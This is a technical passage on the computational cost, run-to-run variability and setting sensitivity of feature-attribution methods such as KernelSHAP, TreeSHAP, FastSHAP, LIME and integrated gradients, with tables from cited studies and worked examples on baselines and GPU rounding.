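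PolySHAP also needs at least as many coalitions as it has terms. Including every group of up to three features takes 298 terms for 12 features and 20,875 for 50. *An Odd Estimator* reduces the number of terms by first fitting a set of decision trees to the outputs, then keeping only the interactions that the trees found important. With about 100 coalitions per feature, the mean squared error of this method, OddSHAP, was 11 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the health survey, 6 times smaller on the crime data and 1.7 times smaller on the film reviews. If Leverage SHAP's error is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, it would need about 11 times as many to match OddSHAP on the health survey and 6 times as many on the crime data.

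Most of these methods fix how they sample coalitions before the model produces any outputs. ShapleyOG instead uses earlier outputs to choose what to evaluate next.

### Coalitions times background rows

All these numbers count coalitions, but each coalition takes one model evaluation per row of background data, and the software averages the outputs. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, treat the choice of coalitions and the choice of background data as separate decisions. With $M$ coalitions and $B$ background rows, the number of evaluations is

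$$N = M \times B$$

Evaluating every coalition removes the sampling error, and for Patel's 12 columns it takes 2.7 times as many evaluations as the 60,000 in the sampled runs. The table shows the cost for different numbers of features, at Patel's speed of about 42 microseconds per evaluation:

| Features | Coalitions | Evaluations with 40 rows | Time at Patel's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 10,240 | 0.4 seconds |
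| 12 | 4,096 | 163,840 | 6.8 seconds |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 million | 55 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 42 million | 29 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 43 billion | 21 days |

For a fast model with up to about 15 features, evaluating every coalition is often more sensible than tuning a sampler. For a slower network that takes 10 milliseconds per input, evaluating every coalition of 12 features would take 27 minutes with 40 background rows, or 41 seconds with a single baseline.

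Some coalitions are equivalent. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an applicant's age determines another column, called life stage. If a program fills in absent features consistently with this dependency, it gets the same output for a coalition containing age whether or not life stage is also present. With 12 features and one such dependency, only 3,072 of the 4,096 coalitions are distinct. Storing and reusing the outputs doesn't change the scores, but filling in features consistently reduced the score for life stage from 0.23 to 0 in this example.

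### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without running the model on each coalition. It can do this because a tree's output for a coalition is a sum over the tree's leaves, and each leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per feature. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes this structure. If a feature is present, its factor is 1 if the input follows the path to the leaf at that feature's splits, and 0 otherwise. If the feature is absent, its factor is the fraction of training records that followed the path at those splits.

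Suppose a tree returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each split sends half of its training records each way. For the input (1, 1), each feature has a factor of 1 when present and 1/2 when absent, so the outputs are 1/4 with neither feature, 1/2 with one and 1 with both. A feature contributes 1/4 if added first and 1/2 if added second, so each Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.375.

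A longer path has more coalitions, but the algorithm doesn't need to list them. To score one of ten features on a path, it needs the sum of the products over all coalitions of the other nine, separately for each coalition size. There are 512 of these coalitions. Let $a_j$ be feature $j$'s factor when absent and $b_j$ its factor when present. Multiplying out

$$\prod_{j=1}^{9}(a_j + b_j\,y)$$

gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of $y^k$ is the sum over all coalitions of size $k$. Nine multiplications by a simple factor therefore replace 512 separate products. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes this as the key idea behind Linear TreeSHAP, a faster version of the algorithm.

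Sarpong and Commey give TreeSHAP's running time as proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The formula doesn't include the number of features, because features that aren't on a leaf's path can't affect that leaf. The forests in the PolySHAP experiments had 10 trees of depth 10 or less. Each tree therefore had at most 1,024 leaves, which puts TreeSHAP's running time at about a million basic steps. The crime data has 101 features, so evaluating every coalition would take $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ evaluations.

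TreeSHAP needs no seed, so its scores for the same trees, input and background can differ only through rounding. Rounding can matter more in faster versions. Linear TreeSHAP reduces the $D^2$ factor to $D$, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable. QuadraSHAP writes each leaf's contribution as an integral and computes it with a quadrature rule, as some versions of integrated gradients do. The integrand is a polynomial, so five points give an exact result for a path with ten features.

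The version of TreeSHAP described so far fills in absent features using the training fractions stored in the tree. Another version uses explicit background data, as KernelSHAP does. The two versions generally compute different quantities, and Mayer and Wüthrich warn that TreeSHAP's scores usually differ from those of sampling methods for this reason. Anyone who uses TreeSHAP to check KernelSHAP should therefore choose the background version and give both methods the same background rows.

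Background data slows TreeSHAP because a simple program compares every input with every background row. Patel's 16,281 test rows and 1,000 background rows would require about 16 million comparisons per tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) avoids this by grouping background rows that behave the same way at a tree's splits and counting each group once. For a tree of a given size, the running time is proportional to the number of inputs plus the number of background rows, instead of their product.

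### Explainers trained once and reused

Neural networks have no such leaves, but a user who needs many maps can train a second network to produce them. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) trains a network to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in one forward pass. The training spreads KernelSHAP's regression over many inputs and uses no correct Shapley values as data. Each step draws an input and some random coalitions, checks how well the network's scores predict the original model's outputs for them, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

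The scores may not have the correct sum, so FastSHAP adds the same amount to each one. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the scores closer to the true values.

On news, census and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. These evaluations used a separate network trained to predict the model's output when some features are missing, so each coalition took one evaluation instead of one per background row. The user had to train both this network and FastSHAP's own. ViT-Shapley applies a similar approach to vision transformers.

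A trained explainer such as FastSHAP is deterministic, but its errors are harder to reduce than KernelSHAP's. A user who doubts a KernelSHAP score can evaluate more coalitions, whereas a FastSHAP user has to train the explainer for longer or start again, and a new training run may give slightly different scores.

The training can be difficult. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to use FastSHAP with BERT. Two language models had to share the GPU's memory, which limited training to one text at a time and 32 coalitions per text. Training was unstable and, after an extensive search for workable settings, took three days on an A100 GPU. The paper argues that the result could be no better than KernelSHAP with 32 samples, which it considers unreliable. This seems too strong, because Jethani and colleagues used only 32 to 64 coalitions per input on tabular data and matched KernelSHAP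 runs that used far more. An explainer can learn from similar inputs, although that may be harder with text.

Whether training is worthwhile depends on the number of maps. If $U$ is the upfront cost, and $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the costs of one map with the existing method and the trained explainer, the break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{U}{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

Three days is 259,200 seconds. If KernelSHAP took 20 seconds per text and the trained explainer took almost no time, training the explainer would save time overall after about 13,000 texts.

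*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports break-even points for a trained explainer that isn't based on Shapley values. Training it for a vision transformer took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. The explainer made up for its training after about 1,200 maps compared with MDA, which runs a separate optimisation for each image, and after about 19,200 compared with ViT-CX, a faster method. If these break-even points are based on elapsed time, the explainer saved about 14 seconds per map over MDA and 0.8 seconds over ViT-CX.

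Small additions to the explainer's running time matter when it saves little time per map. Three refinement steps per map raised the break-even point from 19,200 to 51,800 maps against ViT-CX, but only from 1,190 to 1,240 against MDA.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit one explainer to a whole dataset using predictions the model has already made. Their explainer adds up one learned contribution per feature. Training randomly drops some contributions so that the explainer learns to predict the model's output from whatever features remain. A new map needs no extra model calls, whereas SHAP typically defaults to 500 and LIME to 5,000. This saves a lot of money when the model is a commercial service that charges for each call.

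Rawal and colleagues calculate that the method could produce 13 million maps in the time SHAP takes to produce one. This figure excludes fitting time, which has more effect on how many maps a user must produce before the method saves time. If fitting took an hour and SHAP took 10 seconds per map, the user would need about 360 maps to make up the fitting time, whether the method was a thousand or 13 million times faster per map.

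Rule of Thumb scores also differ in meaning from Shapley values, because they measure how much knowing a feature's value should change one's guess about the model's output. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, Rule of Thumb gave age a negative score, while SHAP gave it a positive one. More SHAP samples wouldn't remove a difference of this kind.

Retraining the model also means training the explainer again, because the old explainer still describes the previous version. The computation saved on new maps then has to offset this additional training.

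## Why repeated runs differ and by how much

Two runs on the same model and input can give different scores for four reasons. The explainer may draw different samples. The software may fill in absent features from different background rows. The model's own output may be random. Finally, a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A fixed seed removes only some of these differences:

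| Source | Example | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the explainer | KernelSHAP's coalitions, LIME's samples | Yes, if the seed controls every draw | More samples |
| Redrawn background data | 100 new training rows for each run | Yes | More rows |
| Random model output | A language model writing an answer | Not the explainer's seed | Several draws per coalition |
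| Rounding on GPUs | Sums over thousands of products | No | Deterministic kernels, higher precision |

### The noise floor

A change in a map is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor, which is how much the map changes when only the seed changes. Patel used the noise floor to test whether grouping ages into bins changes an explanation. Patel kept the same random forest but gave it the midpoint of each person's age bin instead of their exact age. The test covered six versions, using three, five or ten bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

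The table shows the median change in the score for age across 120 people. KernelSHAP's scores are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes, so each method should be compared only with its own floor.

| Bins | KernelSHAP, change | Multiple of its floor | LIME, change | Multiple of its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
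| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Noise floor | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.00226 | 1 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six versions, but LIME's did in only two. One of those two, the version with three equal-numbers bins, was close, and LIME's change fell just below the floor when Patel expressed each score as a share of the map's total.

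Binning can have an effect even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seed with and without binning, so both LIME runs used the same random samples and much of the sampling error cancelled. The noise floor comes from runs with different seeds, whose errors don't cancel in the same way. When the ratio is low, someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't tell the effect of binning from noise.

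The count of two out of six also depends on the number of samples. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so using twelve times as many samples, enough to match KernelSHAP's model evaluations, would lower LIME's floor from 0.0023 to about 0.0007. If LIME's changes in the table stayed the same, they would then exceed the floor in four of the six versions.

KernelSHAP's larger changes aren't necessarily a fault, because part of the change is the forest's real response to a different age. Patel proves that KernelSHAP's scores with binning exactly match those it would give for the original forest if the person and the background rows all had binned ages.

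By contrast, the feature rankings changed little. On a rank correlation where 1 means the same order, two KernelSHAP runs with different seeds typically scored 0.997 and two LIME runs 0.944. With binning, the correlation was 0.979 or higher for KernelSHAP and 0.986 or higher for LIME, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

### When sampling noise is small or large

SHAP sometimes gives nearly identical scores on every run. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets and measured how far each feature's range of scores overlapped with those of other features. On customer churn and diabetes data, SHAP's scores varied so little that no ranges overlapped. On heart disease and mobile phone data, some did overlap, mainly among the less important features.

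The small number of features probably explains part of this. The widely used diabetes dataset has eight features and therefore only 256 coalitions, so a program can evaluate them all.

Conti and colleagues also counted how many of the top features had a reliable order. They required every pair among those features to score at least 0.9 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For a random forest on the heart data, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of inputs, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 36%, with ties included in both figures. The count measures only repeatability, as the researchers point out, so an explainer that always returned the same arbitrary scores would get a perfect result.

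For LIME on images, the number of regions makes a large difference. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a classifier's predictions for scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They divided the pages in several ways and measured the average rank correlation between repeated runs:

| How the page is divided | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
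| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 |
| Text boxes plus a 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 |
| Text boxes plus a 10 by 10 grid | 0.76 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 |

LIME estimates one coefficient per region, so it needs 16 for a 4 by 4 grid but hundreds, from the same number of samples, for a page divided into hundreds of regions. Smaller regions also tend to have less effect on the output, so noise can more easily change their ranking. More samples improved consistency, but finely divided pages needed many more.

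The 4 by 4 grid was the most consistent division but was less accurate than text boxes. In an insertion test, where higher is better, the grid scored 0.59 and text boxes scored 0.76.

### Redrawing the background data

SHAP's scores can vary much more when the software draws new background rows for each run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured this on four datasets with five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Each run used 100 background rows, and five seeds gave ten pairs of runs for every input.

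KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions. That covers every coalition for the three datasets with ten features or fewer, so apart from rounding, the differences on those datasets must come from the background rows. The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs with a different top feature | Inputs where the five runs disagree on the top feature |
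|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, most changes affected the second- or third-ranked feature. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, the top-ranked feature often changed too. The paper suggests that many scores there are small and close together, so a slight change can reorder them. For several models on this dataset, rankings varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

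The study used three metrics. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two maps' scores. The Jaccard distance compares the two sets of top three features and ignores their order. Rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings, giving more weight to the highest-ranked features.

The researchers judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with distances from two null models. For $\ell_2$, a Dirichlet model randomly divides a total importance of 0.4 among the features, twice. For the rankings, a Mallows model generates two slightly scrambled copies of the same order. The researchers varied each model's settings and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

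The share of pairs above the $\ell_2$ threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, 10% to 65% of pairs exceeded the Jaccard threshold, depending on the model and how the software chose the background rows. With randomly drawn rows, 23% to 42% of pairs exceeded the rank-biased overlap threshold for three of the models. The paper concludes that $\ell_2$ distance can create an illusion of stability.

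The thresholds explain part of this contrast. With the paper's settings, the $\ell_2$ threshold for Give Me Some Credit works out to about 0.125. Maps made with 100 random rows differed from those made with all the training rows by 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so the threshold was more than ten times the typical error. The Jaccard threshold was so low that replacing one of the top three features was enough to exceed it. The changes in the top feature are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a null model.

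Using more background rows reduced the differences. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 lowered the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed the differences because every run then used the same rows.

On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks, even with all 790 training rows. This dataset has 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of them. The researchers couldn't eliminate the variation from this sampling because the coalition seed had no effect when the software sampled coalitions. Patel also sampled coalitions, but reseeded the explainer before each explanation and reports that every explanation is reproducible. A user can check whether a seed works by running the explainer twice with the same seed and comparing the results.

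Summarising the training data with k-means clustering made the maps much more consistent but changed the quantity being estimated. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features with k-means differed from those with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random rows.

Repeating these experiments is slow. One configuration took about 24 hours on an L40S GPU to explain 9,000 borrowers, so five runs took about five days. Each map required 102,400 model evaluations (1,024 coalitions × 100 background rows) and took 9.6 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, a single run with 1,600 of them would take about 16 days.

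The study also retrained the models with different seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A retrained model may use different features, so the changes from retraining aren't explainer noise.

### Models that give random answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied how this affects Shapley values. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a list of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, then repeated the question with subsets (coalitions) of the symptoms. The output $v(S)$ for a coalition $S$ was the similarity between its answer and the original one.

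With two symptoms, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

When the two scores are added, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ cancel, leaving $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$. But if the program runs the model again for every term, $v(\{1\})$ might be 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. The sum of the scores would then be 0.1 too high, even if every other output stayed the same.

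Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it gives the correct sum and, with ten symptoms, cuts the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. But the resulting map reflects only one random set of answers, and Naudot and colleagues warn that it may understate the model's randomness.

Alternatively, the program can query the model several times for each coalition and average the outputs. This gives steadier scores, but averaging ten outputs per coalition takes ten times as many calls. Storing and reusing the averages would also give the correct sum.

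Seeding the explainer doesn't control the model's choice of words. Setting the model's temperature to 0 makes it always choose the most probable word, but the text can still vary. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may change. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% at temperature 0 when only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size changed.

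### Rounding on GPUs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers that a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart. Let $a = 100{,}000{,}000$, $b = -100{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$. Then $(a+b)+c = 0+1 = 1$. But $b+c$ is −99,999,999, which rounds to −100,000,000, so $a+(b+c) = 0$.

Neural networks add up huge numbers of products, and a GPU divides this work among many threads. With atomic additions, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues tested operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on an H100 GPU in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024). Nine operations gave varying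 results, with average relative differences of up to five parts per million.

Three of the nine were the one-, two- and three-dimensional versions of transposed convolution, which is also the calculation that carries a gradient back through a convolutional layer. Gradient maps of image classifiers may therefore vary slightly between runs even when the method draws no random numbers.

The order of additions also depends on the kernel, the small GPU program that carries out an operation. Some software chooses kernels by autotuning, timing several and keeping the fastest. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists autotuning as another cause of variation. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an autotuning search on the same GPU, it chose a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes.

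Batch size can also change which kernel the GPU uses. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied the same input by a matrix both alone and in a batch of 16. The outputs typically differed by 0.0005 or 0.0012, depending on which of two 16-bit formats the GPU used. The largest output stayed the same in all 10,000 trials. Running KernelSHAP with larger batches to save time may introduce similar differences.

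Different GPUs may also use different kernels. Cooper and colleagues ran seven 32-bit matrix multiplications with NVIDIA's standard library on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, and none gave identical results on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, at least 88% of the output values differed, but by no more than about five parts per million of the output's scale.

A literature search found no measurements of how these differences affect saliency maps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the differences are probably a few parts per million, much smaller than sampling noise. For comparison, Patel's KernelSHAP runs typically differ by 0.0003. In 16-bit arithmetic, the differences could be about as large as sampling noise.

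Rounding could have a larger effect when a ReLU's input is very close to zero, because a tiny change can then switch the gradient at that unit between 0 and 1. Rounding is also a risk when the top two classes have nearly equal scores. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that numerical differences become visible when they change the leading class. A program that always explains the top class would then explain a different class on the next run, so it is safer to specify the class in advance.

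Deterministic kernels fix the order of the additions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how much time they take:

| Task | Usual version | Deterministic version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sums of 4.2 million numbers, V100 | 6.46 ms | 6.47 ms | 1.00 |
| 100 sums of 4.2 million numbers, GH200 | 3.02 ms | 3.16 ms | 1.05 |
| Adding table rows at chosen positions, H100 | 0.013 ms | 0.161 ms | 12.6 |
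| One prediction by a graph neural network, H100 | 2.17 ms | 3.92 ms | 1.8 |

The extra time is negligible for simple sums, but it adds up for methods that run a network many times. At these speeds, 1,000 forward passes through the graph network would take 3.9 seconds instead of 2.2. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplications that give the same result at any batch size. Their own kernels also give identical results on all three types of GPU, but they cover only the network's linear layers.

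Software settings don't guarantee determinism. According to *EigenAI* (2026), the deterministic options in PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation in PyTorch.

### Measuring each source separately

Changing one thing at a time shows where the differences come from:

1. Run the explainer twice with the same seed, background rows, batch size and GPU. If the maps differ, the cause is rounding, a random model or a seed that doesn't control every draw.
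2. Keep the background rows fixed and run the explainer $R$ times with different seeds. This measures sampling noise.
3. Keep the explainer's seed fixed and draw new background rows $R$ times. Evaluating every coalition, where possible, keeps sampling noise out of the result.
4. If the model's output is random, keep the coalitions and background rows fixed and collect new outputs $R$ times.
5. Repeat one run with a different batch size, and on each type of GPU that will produce maps.

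Five runs are enough for a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation from five runs is typically off by about 35%, compared with 10% for 50 runs. Testing many inputs makes the average more reliable. Conti and colleagues found that their results changed little with fewer runs, although five runs made the features in the mobile phone data look more distinct than they were.

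Measuring both magnitudes and ranks is important. Patel found clear changes in KernelSHAP's scores while the rankings barely changed, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, small changes in the scores often reordered the features. Useful measures include the median difference in each score, the rank correlation, and how often two runs differ in their top feature or top three.

For a single decision, a table can show the spread directly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives this one for a loan applicant whom the model rated a bad credit risk with 94% probability:

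| Feature | Median score | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

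No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

### Fixed seeds and averaging

A fixed seed would have hidden this variation. One seed gives savings a score of 0.028 and another gives it 0.065. If the seed works properly, rerunning with either one returns the same score, but that score is no closer to the target. Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs and reproducing results, but it also lets someone choose a seed that gives a convenient explanation.

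Averaging five runs with different seeds takes five times as much computation as one run and cuts the typical error by a little more than half. A single run with five times as many samples takes about as long and is usually about as accurate, but it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

If a program evaluates every coalition, averaging five maps that each use a different set of 100 background rows gives exactly the map for all 500 rows. Averaging doesn't correct an error that every run shares, such as the shift caused by summarising the background with k-means.

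Users who explain a whole dataset can save time by measuring the spread on a sample. At the measured speed, five runs for all 9,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit would take five days, while five runs for 200 would take less than three hours.

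## Which settings must be chosen and how much they change the result

Using more samples makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't remove the difference between maps made with different baselines, because the baseline helps define the quantity that the method estimates. Anyone reading a map therefore needs to know the values of such defining settings and how much other reasonable values would change the map.

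Sensitivity to settings is how much a saliency map changes when the settings change but the input and model stay the same. Papers on explanations often use "sensitivity" differently. For example, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

### The settings of each method

The table groups each method's settings by what they affect. Post-processing settings change only how the finished scores look. The table omits the target output, a defining setting that every method needs.

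| Method | Defining settings | Precision settings | Seed | Common post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | None | None | No | Absolute values, merging colour channels |
| Input × Gradient | Zero point, set by preprocessing | None | No | Merging colour channels |
| Guided backpropagation | None | None | No | Merging colour channels |
| Grad-CAM | Layer | None | No | Enlarging the grid |
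| DeepLIFT | Baseline, rule for non-linear units | None | Only for random baselines | Merging colour channels |
| LRP | Rule and its parameters for each layer | None | No | Merging colour channels |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline, path | Steps, integration rule | Only for random baselines | Absolute values, merging colour channels |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Noise level | Noisy copies | Yes | Absolute values, merging colour channels |
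| GradientSHAP | Baseline data, added noise | Draws | Yes | Merging colour channels |
| Occlusion | Patch size and shape, fill value | Stride | Only for random fill | Enlarging the grid |
| LIME | Superpixels or bins, fill value, sampling distribution, distance measure, kernel width, penalty, feature selection | Samples | Yes | Showing only the top features |
| RISE | Grid size, share of cells left visible, fill value | Masks | Yes | Rescaling |
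| Score-CAM | Layer | None | No | Enlarging the grid |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Mask size, blur radius, penalties, size of shifts | Search steps, step size | Yes | Enlarging the mask |
| KernelSHAP | Background data, output scale, feature selection | Coalitions | Yes | Showing only the top features |
| Permutation sampling | Background data, output scale | Orders | Yes | Showing only the top features |
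| TreeSHAP | Version, background data if used | None | No | Showing only the top features |
| FastSHAP | How absent features are filled in | Network design, training length | During training | Showing only the top features |

The number of search steps in Meaningful Perturbation is a borderline case. It would be a pure precision setting if the search settled on one mask, but more steps don't always bring the mask closer to a final answer. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tracked one search, run on a photograph of a couch with the classifier ResNet-50. The mask was stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289 to 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449.

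Post-processing can also hide information. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), it is common practice to keep only the absolute values of the scores. A pixel that counts against the output then looks the same as one that supports it.

### Why a count of settings is misleading

The table treats superpixels as a single LIME setting, but the algorithm that creates them has its own settings. pydocs' *quickshift* lists one for the balance between colour and position, two that control how many clusters form, and others for smoothing, colour conversion and the seed. The Python package visualime offers four segmentation algorithms, each with its own defaults.

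LIME's seed can also affect more than precision. Its documentation lists a separate seed for segmenting images, which the software draws at random if the user leaves it blank. If a different seed changes the superpixels, it changes the features themselves, and taking more samples won't remove the difference.

The number of settings also depends on the software. TrustyAI's version of LIME, unlike the original package, has settings for how often to retry sampling and what share of the samples must have a different label.

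Settings can also interact. According to visualime's *Image Segmentation* page, one segmentation algorithm produces segments of very different sizes, which makes the package's default distance measure unsuitable. A user who switches to that algorithm will therefore probably need to change the distance measure as well.

### The baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's difference from the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline therefore scores 0, however strongly the network depends on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0. Boggust and colleagues point out that in an X-ray these pixels may show a fracture, which the map would mark as unimportant.

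Take a simplified fracture detector that looks at three neighbouring pixels. Its output is the average brightness of the outer two minus the brightness of the middle one:

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_3}{2} - x_2$$

If the bone has a brightness of 0.8 and the fracture is black, the output is 0.8. The table shows the exact integrated-gradients scores with two baselines:

| Baseline | Bone, left | Fracture | Bone, right | Sum |
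|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black (0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Unbroken bone (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The two maps highlight none of the same pixels. The model outputs 0 for both baselines and both sets of scores have the correct sum, so the completeness gap can help choose the number of steps but not the baseline. A white baseline would only move the problem to white pixels.

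Some diseases appear in medical data as the absence of a normal feature. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary, and some disorders of the oesophagus appear in pressure recordings as the absence of the normal pattern. Low values in these recordings indicate disease, so a baseline of zeros matches the diseased regions and suppresses their attribution scores.

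Blurred images and random noise don't make the method blind to one particular colour, but the model was probably never trained on anything like them, so its gradients may be unreliable there. Averaging over real training images avoids that problem, but those images come from other patients with different anatomy. Geiger and colleagues use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's image, like the unbroken bone in the example. This gave more accurate maps than the standard baselines on three medical datasets.

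They also prove that the error in the map is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline and an ideal healthy version. A closer baseline lowers this limit but doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The approach also requires a second model with its own settings. For example, the diffusion version adds noise to the image before reconstructing it, and the user has to choose how much noise to add.

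*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of microscope slides. The classifiers' inputs are lists of numbers that summarise small patches of tissue. A baseline of zero has no clear meaning for these inputs, and the dataset's average tends to resemble the most common class, so the paper explains tumour slides using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline.

The choice can also decide which method wins a comparison. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. Spectral IG is the paper's own method, and higher scores are better:

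| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Guided IG scores higher than integrated gradients with the first two baselines and lower with the third. Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred image nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients, which is a larger improvement than switching to Guided IG and keeping the zero baseline.

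### Other defining settings

In occlusion, the fill value plays the same role as a baseline image. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a network that finds flooded areas in radar images. Water looks dark in these images, so filling a patch with the lowest pixel value makes it look like water instead of removing information. With this fill, nearly all regions appeared to support the prediction. With the average value of dry land, water counted against the prediction in some of the same images, including the most heavily flooded ones.

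The maps made with the lowest value were also less accurate. When Schlegel and Hänsch removed the regions that these maps ranked highest, the network's accuracy hardly fell at first. Shuffling the pixels within each patch gave a third kind of map, which highlighted shorelines.

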